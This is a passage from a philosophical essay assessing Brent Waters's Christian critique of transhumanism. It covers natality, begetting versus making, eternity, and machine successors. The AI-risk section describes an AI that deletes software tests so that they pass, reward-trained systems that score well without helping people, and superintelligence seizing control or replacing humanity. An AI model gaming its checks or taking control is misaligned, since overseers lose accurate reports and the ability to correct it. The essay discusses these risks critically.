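More also denies that transhumanists seek perfection. He says they want continual improvement with no final state, and he coined the word "extropia" for this as an alternative to utopia. That corrects Waters's description but doesn't remove his worry. If the standard of a good memory keeps rising, people with ordinary memories may be treated as defective, even if nobody has defined a perfect one. But More wants individuals to choose their own improvements, whereas governments forced eugenics on people. To support his warning, Waters would have to show how free choices about enhancement turn into pressure on everyone else. That could easily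 happen in a competitive job market, but he doesn't make the argument.

Waters connects the wish for perfection with nihilism, the belief that the world has no purpose and that people can only impose their will on it. Nihilism alarmed Friedrich Nietzsche, who hoped that a higher being, the Übermensch, would overcome it. The transhumanist Max More equates the Übermensch with his "Optimal Persona", the ideal self that each person should work towards. Waters replies that More has left out what made the Übermensch noble. Nietzsche admired the ancient Greeks for embracing suffering and tragedy, and he thought the Übermensch would love its fate, including its death. Transhumanists are trying to escape that fate, and Waters asks what noble thing is left for them to will if they can't love it.

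In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) admits that he borrows selectively from Nietzsche. He says that Nietzsche directly influenced transhumanism through the idea that life must always overcome itself. But he rejects eternal recurrence, the idea that everything repeats forever, as implausible and incompatible with progress, although Nietzsche thought it inseparable from the Übermensch. He adds that Nietzsche, who disliked philosophical systems, could hardly object to others choosing among his ideas.

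Waters is right that the Optimal Persona is not really Nietzsche's Übermensch, but More loses little by conceding this, since he can drop the name and keep the aim of becoming wiser and more capable. It is also odd for Waters to recommend the love of fate. In *Man Reconstructed* he says Christians should neither fear nor love death, while in the lecture he says they are free to love their fate because God has already taken it up into eternal life. The two remarks are consistent if Christians love what God does with death and not death itself, but Nietzsche would have regarded that as another way of avoiding the tragedy.

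### Birth, begetting and making

Waters also objects to More's ideal self because More wants to transform individuals quickly, whereas in the past humanity improved from one generation to the next. This objection leads Waters to natality, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's term for the human capacity to begin something new, which each birth shows. Arendt thought that although everyone must die, people are born in order to begin. A child resembles her parents but is also someone they could not have predicted, so a society that has children keeps both its memory and the chance to change.

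According to Waters, people who are fixated on death come to value survival above everything else, and a child then only reminds them that they will die. They see the future as a longer version of their own present, so they have no reason to look after institutions for later generations. He calls this a tyranny of the present over the future, and complains that transhumanists have little of substance to say about birth.

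The claim about fixation is doubtful as psychology. People who take pills for their blood pressure don't love their children any less, and Bostrom's boy wants his grandmother to live because he loves her. Death also cuts the ties between generations that Waters values. But longer lives would leave room for fewer births, whatever anyone's state of mind, because births must equal deaths in a steady population. Eight billion people who each live eighty years can have about 100 million births a year. If they live a thousand years, they can have only eight million, and if nobody dies, they can have none. Settling space could put this off for a long time, and old people can begin new things too. Still, a person need not believe in God to think a world with very few children would be worse. Waters doesn't make this calculation, though it would help his case more than the claim about fixation does.

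He also uses O'Donovan's distinction between begetting and making, from *Begotten or Made?* (1984). Parents beget a child who shares their nature and is their equal, whereas a maker designs a thing to serve a purpose, so it is never his equal and never entirely free of his intentions. O'Donovan was writing about reproductive technology, but Waters extends the idea to people who redesign themselves and argues that they would become slaves to their own design.

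The distinction is most convincing when parents choose a child's traits, because the child must then live with somebody else's plan. Even so, parents can treat a child conceived in a laboratory as a complete equal, and many do. It is harder to see how people enslave themselves by changing themselves. A man who gives up drinking makes his later self conform to his present will, and most people would say he becomes freer. Waters could reply that the man is recovering a good he did not invent, while More's followers invent the ideal they pursue. His objection would then be to the lack of any standard outside the will, a subject he took up again in 2017.

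### Mastery and attention

Following Grant, Waters says modern people have a will to mastery. Control is normally a means to something else, as when a doctor controls an infection so that the patient can go home. Waters thinks people now often seek control only to gain more control, and can't say what it is for. He admits mastery has made life healthier and more comfortable, but says he does not know whether the gains outweigh the losses.

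Transhumanists do say what they want control for. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* lists longer and healthier lives, better memory, richer emotions and greater well-being, and offers them as an alternative to warnings against playing God. These are ordinary goods, and wanting them isn't circular. Waters's complaint applies better to the idea that life needs no goal beyond further growth. More's *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress* argues that long lives would not be meaningless, because meaning comes from continuous development and not from fixed endpoints. This is a reasonable account of an activity like learning the piano, but a less satisfying answer to someone who asks which developments are worth having.

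Waters suggests a remedy from the British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who used the word "unselfing" for learning, through love, to see another person as real and separate. The ego makes this difficult because it is drawn to fantasies with itself at the centre. For Murdoch, people are free when they see clearly, and someone who sees clearly enough may find that there is only one thing to do. Waters thinks such a person would ask what is going on before asking what she wanted to do about it. Parents would receive a child instead of managing a reproductive project, and dying people would accept that they had a part in a story that will continue without them.

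This is good advice, and Murdoch worked it out without believing in a personal God, so Waters can offer it to people who don't share his faith. But unselfing does not require mortality. Waters writes that only finite and mortal beings can attend to the good of other such beings, but he gives no separate argument for this. A nurse with three hundred years of experience might be very good at attending to her patients. Christians also believe that God attends to mortals, although Waters could answer that God became mortal for this reason.

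Waters needs arguments that work outside the church, because Baldwin has doubted whether a culture as lost as Waters describes would listen to an appeal to Christ. Yet he is severe with secular critics who make no such appeal. Reviewing a book against transhumanism by the philosopher Robert Frodeman, Waters (2020) finds promise in its call for a life with limits, rooted in physical places and natural rhythms, but complains that Frodeman never explains what human life is for and so falls back on fear for the survival of the species. Waters's own answer is fellowship with God. Anyone who rejects that answer is left with the ideas of natality and unselfing, which support gratitude and care for the young but don't rule out a much longer life.

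### Christians who want to go beyond limits

Some Christians think God wants people to exceed their present limits. Hefner, whose idea of the "created co-creator" Waters had already criticised in *From Human to Posthuman*, holds that God gave humans the drive to transcend what evolution made them. DeBaets explains that Hefner regards this drive as grace rather than rebellion. But he also calls the co-creator "an inveterate sinner" who must plan for sin and finitude as a good engineer plans for faults. DeBaets thinks Hefner overemphasises freedom and Waters overemphasises finitude, and she uses each to correct the other.

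Writing as a Mormon, Lincoln Cannon (2026) goes further in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*. He appeals to theosis, the old Christian teaching that people can become like God, and cites the New Testament's promises that believers will share in the divine nature and do greater works than Jesus did. He compares resurrection to moving a mind into a sturdier material. He also argues that human nature has always changed, so people who want to keep it as it is are themselves proposing a radical change.

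Waters agrees that God will transform human beings, and says in the lecture that humans will contribute, but he insists that Christ, not human will, determines what they become. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, the theologian Ted Peters (2024) reports Ronald Cole-Turner's reply that God's grace always works through created things, including technology. Waters can't dismiss this easily, because he calls medicine a healing art that should reveal Christ. If God can work through a surgeon who repairs a heart, showing that God could not work through one who slows its ageing requires a further argument. Waters can still say that people should not decide for themselves what God is doing. That is a good reason for caution, and it also applies to those who defend the present lifespan.

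### Eternity and endless time

Waters ultimately relies on a distinction between immortality and eternity. In *Man Reconstructed*, he says that transhumanists seek immortality, while Christians await eternity. Immortality is endless time, whereas eternity is what the lecture calls "eternal and timeless fellowship with God". People can't build or earn eternity, and they reach it through death.

Peters explains why a Christian might think endless time a poor substitute for salvation. He calls technological immortality "unredeemed" because it would prolong human sin and estrangement from God indefinitely. People who are cruel or selfish at eighty could remain so forever. His argument requires only that living longer does not by itself make anyone better, so he need not claim that death is good. He would welcome useful enhancements as long as nobody mistook them for salvation.

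Waters can use the distinction to answer critics who say that Christians and transhumanists want the same thing. It also explains how he can admit he would enjoy a very long life without placing his hope in it. But it gives him no reason to refuse such a life, since a believer could live for a thousand years and still await eternity.

Christians believe that the risen will not die but will still be creatures, and they have traditionally said the same of angels. So being a creature can't require being mortal, though it may well require being finite, because the risen will still depend on God and will not be God. Waters could reply that mortality is good in this life but has no place in the next. He says something similar in the lecture about marriage and family, which are good but will no longer be necessary in eternity, when husbands, wives, parents and children become brothers and sisters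 in Christ. But then mortality would be good for the sake of something else, such as making room for children or teaching people to rely on God, and anyone who could achieve those things another way would have less reason to accept death.

The word "timeless" is also hard to reconcile with Waters's insistence that the risen have bodies. DeBaets points out that the risen Jesus ate and drank with his followers and still bore his scars. Eating takes time, so if risen life is bodily in anything like this way, it looks more like endless time in God's company than an escape from time. Waters could still say that this life differs from the one Moravec imagines because God gives it and shares it. But he would then be defending dependence on God more than mortality, and people can depend on God however long they live.

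## Machine successors and the debate about AI risk

Moravec expected machines to surpass humanity whether or not people joined them by uploading their minds. Rejecting pattern identity therefore leaves open whether machine successors are coming and what people would lose if they came. Waters has written very little about the machines themselves, though he has discussed the potential loss at length.

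### The "death wish"

In the 2007 lecture on CBHD's site, Waters says that the optimism of the posthuman project hides a "death-wish for the human species". He credits the idea to Ramsey, who wrote about genetic control in *Fabricated Man* (1970). Waters says transhumanists have no open desire to exterminate humankind. He calls extinction a possible result but doubts that it is the most likely one. He thinks technology may instead produce a new species that people judge to be superior but that lacks the weaknesses that allow humans to be humane. He concludes that humankind stands to lose "its humanity" rather than its existence.

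Waters later put this criticism more harshly, asking in *Man Reconstructed* whether transhumanists are "effectively willing the death of humankind". After he retired, he told the podcast Think Biblically that they are ultimately arguing "for the extinction of human beings" in order to create something better. He reasoned that eliminating finitude and mortality eliminates humans.

Extinction in this sense follows from Waters's definition of a human. If a treatment made everyone now alive unable to die, no humans would be left by that definition, although the same people would still be alive. If a virus killed everyone, no humans would be left either, but eight billion people would have died. Calling both cases "extinction" makes the treatment sound as bad as the virus. Waters's earlier wording is better because it refers to something the survivors themselves might lose.

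The charge fits Kurzweil badly. Molhoek and Peters (2024), in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, list him among the signers of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety. The signers want governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Kurzweil may be wrong about what makes people human, but he evidently wants them to survive. Moravec is a fairer target because he was content for biological humans to retire into obscurity.

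### What Waters has said about AI

Waters came closest to discussing AI risk when he talked to Bovey in 2014. He predicted that AI would run a future generation of weapons because the human brain is too slow. Technology has no life of its own, he said, but this development suggests that "we are not in control of it." He had made a similar point about the internet in the lecture. Its promoters promised easy access to information, he said, and few people foresaw the fraud and the child predators. Yet nobody seriously proposes to give it up.

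Waters is describing people who can't stop developing a technology, rather than a machine that resists being stopped. People who worry about AI also recognize this problem. In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Molhoek and Peters note that no moratorium followed.

In 2017 Waters listed robots and AI "enslaving or obliterating humankind" among critics' worries, along with environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction. He noted the optimists' reply that many of these dangers are only potential and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He found much truth in this reply, but he soon left the question of catastrophe because he thought the optimists had overlooked the losses that come with mastery even when nothing goes wrong. He quoted a Spanish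 proverb that Grant liked: "Take what you want, said God—take it and pay for it".

Waters's recent remarks on AI are brief. On Think Biblically he warned people in their twenties and thirties against trusting technology too much, and said that for all the hype, AI is "still pretty stupid". In *Sacred in the Everyday*, a 2025 interview with Summit Ministries, he doubted that AI would make anyone more creative, since a person who has something else do the work is hardly creating. He added an old argument that only God creates and people imitate. But if people also imitate, being an imitation does not make a machine's picture worse than a painter's. Waters gives a better reason when he says that people learn to imitate God's creativity by paying attention to the world, since a painter who hands the work to a machine loses that practice.

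In the same interview he explains why he now writes about other things. He had spent his career on subjects such as genetic engineering, transhumanism and war, and realised that he had almost no direct experience of them. Then he fell seriously ill and spent a month in hospital, where nurses and therapists helped him learn to walk and feed himself again. His book *Common Callings and Ordinary Virtues* is about chores, marriage and work. He still wants technology to be a servant and not a master, a remark he made about phones and family dinners. None of these remarks concerns whether people could control a machine far more capable than themselves, so the comparison below with writers on AI risk is not his.

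### How the forecasts have fared

Waters's comment about stupidity does not match what some forecasters expect. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up research on their own successors and surpass the best humans at nearly everything by about the end of 2027.

If that is right, machines will overtake people slightly before Kurzweil's date of 2029 and more than ten years before Moravec's date of 2040. The scenario is still a forecast that depends on AI speeding up AI research as much as the group expects. But sceptics can no longer dismiss Kurzweil's date as far too early, as many did when he announced it.

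ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from an Australian group on Christianity and science, describes Kurzweil's version of the Turing test as a conversation lasting several hours with a sophisticated judge. This is harder to pass than a short chat, but it measures how well a machine imitates a person. A machine that outdid every expert could still fail because its answers were too good to seem human.

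Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected robots to match lizards, then mice, then monkeys before they reasoned like people, but language models learned to write and program without first learning to move like an animal. His estimate of the brain's computing power may have led him to a cautious date. He also expected machines to be conscious, whereas *AI 2027* concerns what machines can do and leaves open whether they will be conscious.

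Forecasts of uploading have not moved earlier in the same way. A full emulation of a human brain is probably still decades away, so machines may surpass people long before anyone can be uploaded. Moravec proposed uploading because he did not want to be a spectator when that happened. On present forecasts he would still be one for many years, unless the machines worked out how to upload him. This makes Waters's arguments against leaving the body less urgent and his arguments about machines replacing people more urgent.

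### Would a worthy successor be good enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that the machines will have goals nobody chose. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but engineers can't tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue once it is powerful. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, could therefore pursue some strange goal and kill everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building one.

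Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, also fears that AI systems could take control from people. Training rewards the systems for high scores rather than for helping people, so they can learn to score well without helping anyone.

Other writers would accept machines replacing humanity if the machines were good enough. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks succession is inevitable because no single authority governs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He suggests that people could regard these beings with pride as their offspring, much as Moravec did. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", which would have to be conscious and keep developing new kinds of value. He doubts that a careless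 race between companies will produce one.

Waters objects to the transhumanist project itself, so he would be dissatisfied even if it went as planned. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has long called himself a transhumanist and would like people to live far longer and become far more capable. A reliable way to control superintelligence would remove his main reason for stopping its development. It would not answer Waters's objection and might strengthen it, because a machine that carried out every human wish would be the most powerful instrument of mastery ever built.

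Waters is most useful against Sutton and Faggella when he asks by what standard the new species would be superior. Even if every step of Sutton's argument is sound, it shows only that the more intelligent will prevail, not that they deserve to. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Waters on this point, since they deny that greater intelligence brings better goals.

Faggella does require a successor to have consciousness and new kinds of value, but people could still lose something if a successor met that standard. A father who meets a cleverer child would not agree to exchange his daughter for her, because his love for his daughter doesn't depend on how clever she is. In the lecture, Waters speaks of the bonds of affection and sacrifice that link one generation to the next, and these are also bonds between particular people. If humanity disappeared, a galaxy full of brilliant machines would not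 restore those bonds, and people don't have to believe in God to see that as a loss.

The father isn't wrong to be biased, though Faggella could object to his bias and argue that the universe would contain more of value with the machines in charge. It is unclear whose point of view "the universe" stands for in that argument. Waters can answer that God made human creatures and called them good, so their worth never depended on being the most capable beings around. Someone who doesn't share his faith can still say that humans' claim to go on living doesn't lapse when something smarter arrives.

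Waters says in the lecture that human life flourishes when one generation surrenders itself to the next. Moravec could respond that if parents should make way for their children, humanity should make way for the children of its minds. Waters would have to reply that machines are made and not begotten, so calling them children is only a figure of speech. That reply has some force, because parents expect their children to have children of their own, whereas Moravec's machines would end the human line. But if the machines were conscious and humans had raised them with care, their different origin alone would be a weak reason to refuse them any inheritance.

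A stronger reason not to hand control to machines is that nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. If people made a mistake about this, they would leave the universe to something with no inner life, and the handover may be impossible to undo. Waters's warning about irreversibility, which he took from the story of Beatrice, applies here too.

### What the maker intended

An AI that was never human needs no uploading, so the case against pattern identity does not bear on whether people can build or control it. The evidence about embodied minds does not bear on this either, because a machine without a body could still run a laboratory, a bank or an army, even if it cannot understand warmth as people do.

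Waters's account of artefacts seems more directly relevant to control. In *Man Reconstructed* he writes that an artefact "can never be genuinely free from the originating intentions" of its maker. If this were literally true of AI, the makers' good intentions would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend.

Ted Peters's *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025) distinguishes two ways an AI can fail to do what its makers meant, even though they shaped it. Outer alignment means choosing a reward that captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system really pursues it, even in new situations. Suppose a company trains an AI to repair software and rewards it whenever the automatic tests pass. If the AI learns to delete the tests, the company has chosen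 a bad reward, which is a failure of outer alignment. If the reward is sound, the AI might still learn some other goal that happens to earn high marks in training and follow that goal once it is at work, which is a failure of inner alignment.

Waters knows that things don't always do what their makers planned. He says so about the internet, and Dr Rappaccini, in Hawthorne's story, did not intend to kill his daughter. Waters is probably making a claim about the status of made things instead of predicting how they will behave. On this reading, a made thing lacks a child's freedom because it exists for somebody else's purpose, even when it serves that purpose badly. That is consistent with the danger of misaligned AI, but it does not help engineers prevent it.

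Waters may be more helpful about what an engineer should aim at. Peters asks which human values AI should match, and Waters thinks that people often want the wrong things and seek control without knowing what it is for. Molhoek and Peters, writing about sin, make the related point that an AI that obeys a malicious person is under human control and still dangerous. Alignment with the user's wishes is therefore not enough, but it still matters, because a society has to be able to direct its machines before it can direct them towards the good.

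### Christian writing on superintelligence

Recent Christian writers worry more about machines that might become people than about mind uploading. Peters does not cite Waters in his reference list or in the endnotes to the brief he wrote with Braden Molhoek. Peters thinks intelligence requires a self, a centre of awareness that sets its own goals, and he finds none in current AI. In July 2025 he judged human-level AI and superintelligence "unlikely though not impossible". That now looks too sceptical, and his definition would not make anyone safer in any case, since an autopilot can fly a plane into a mountain without having a self.

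Peters mainly worries about what people would owe a machine that was a person. If governments forbid superintelligence, nobody may ever learn whether a machine could become a person. If engineers build one and force it to obey, they may be enslaving someone. Peters quotes Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, who says that a computer has no will of its own and that treating it as a person is a category error. The Romanian Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu, by contrast, sees nothing in Christian teaching that forbids an AI from becoming a person or bearing God's image. He thinks Christians should welcome AIs as neighbours if real selves can arise without biology, which he calls "a big if".

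Waters's principle suggests the opposite, since he writes that the made cannot fully share "the equal fellowship of the begotten". People could use this to excuse treating a conscious machine badly. But O'Donovan directed his warning at the makers, and read that way it suggests a way out of Peters's dilemma. If it is wrong to make a person to serve a purpose, engineers should not try to make machine persons, and curiosity about whether they could is a weak reason to go ahead.

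*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican offices, treats AI as a tool and draws mainly on popes, Church councils and older thinkers such as Aquinas. In a passage Peters quotes, it insists that human intelligence must direct AI so that it respects human dignity. It also says that the danger AI weapons pose to humanity's survival demands serious attention, and warns that people who put their own creation in God's place become enslaved to it. Waters had given much the same warning about people who redesign themselves. Pope Leo XIV returned to the threat to human dignity in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, as Baylor Line's *Ancient Wisdom and Artificial Intelligence* reports. CFR's *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* reports that Nobel laureates then met in response to the encyclical to discuss AI and nuclear war.

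Some American evangelical leaders went further in a May 2025 open letter to President Trump, which Peters also quotes. They asked for AI tools that cure diseases but not for "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, and one can agree with it without taking any view on uploading or on whether death is good.

The Christian Transhumanist Association would rather give human-level AI a Christian character. Its paper *Super-Intelligence* proposes building in figures such as the Good Shepherd and the Suffering Servant. The Association does not expect human-level AI for a decade or more, and it suggests that such an AI might conclude that Jesus best represents the Creator. The proposal names some admirable goals but does not explain how to make an AI hold them, and an AI could describe the Good Shepherd perfectly without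 sharing his concern for others.
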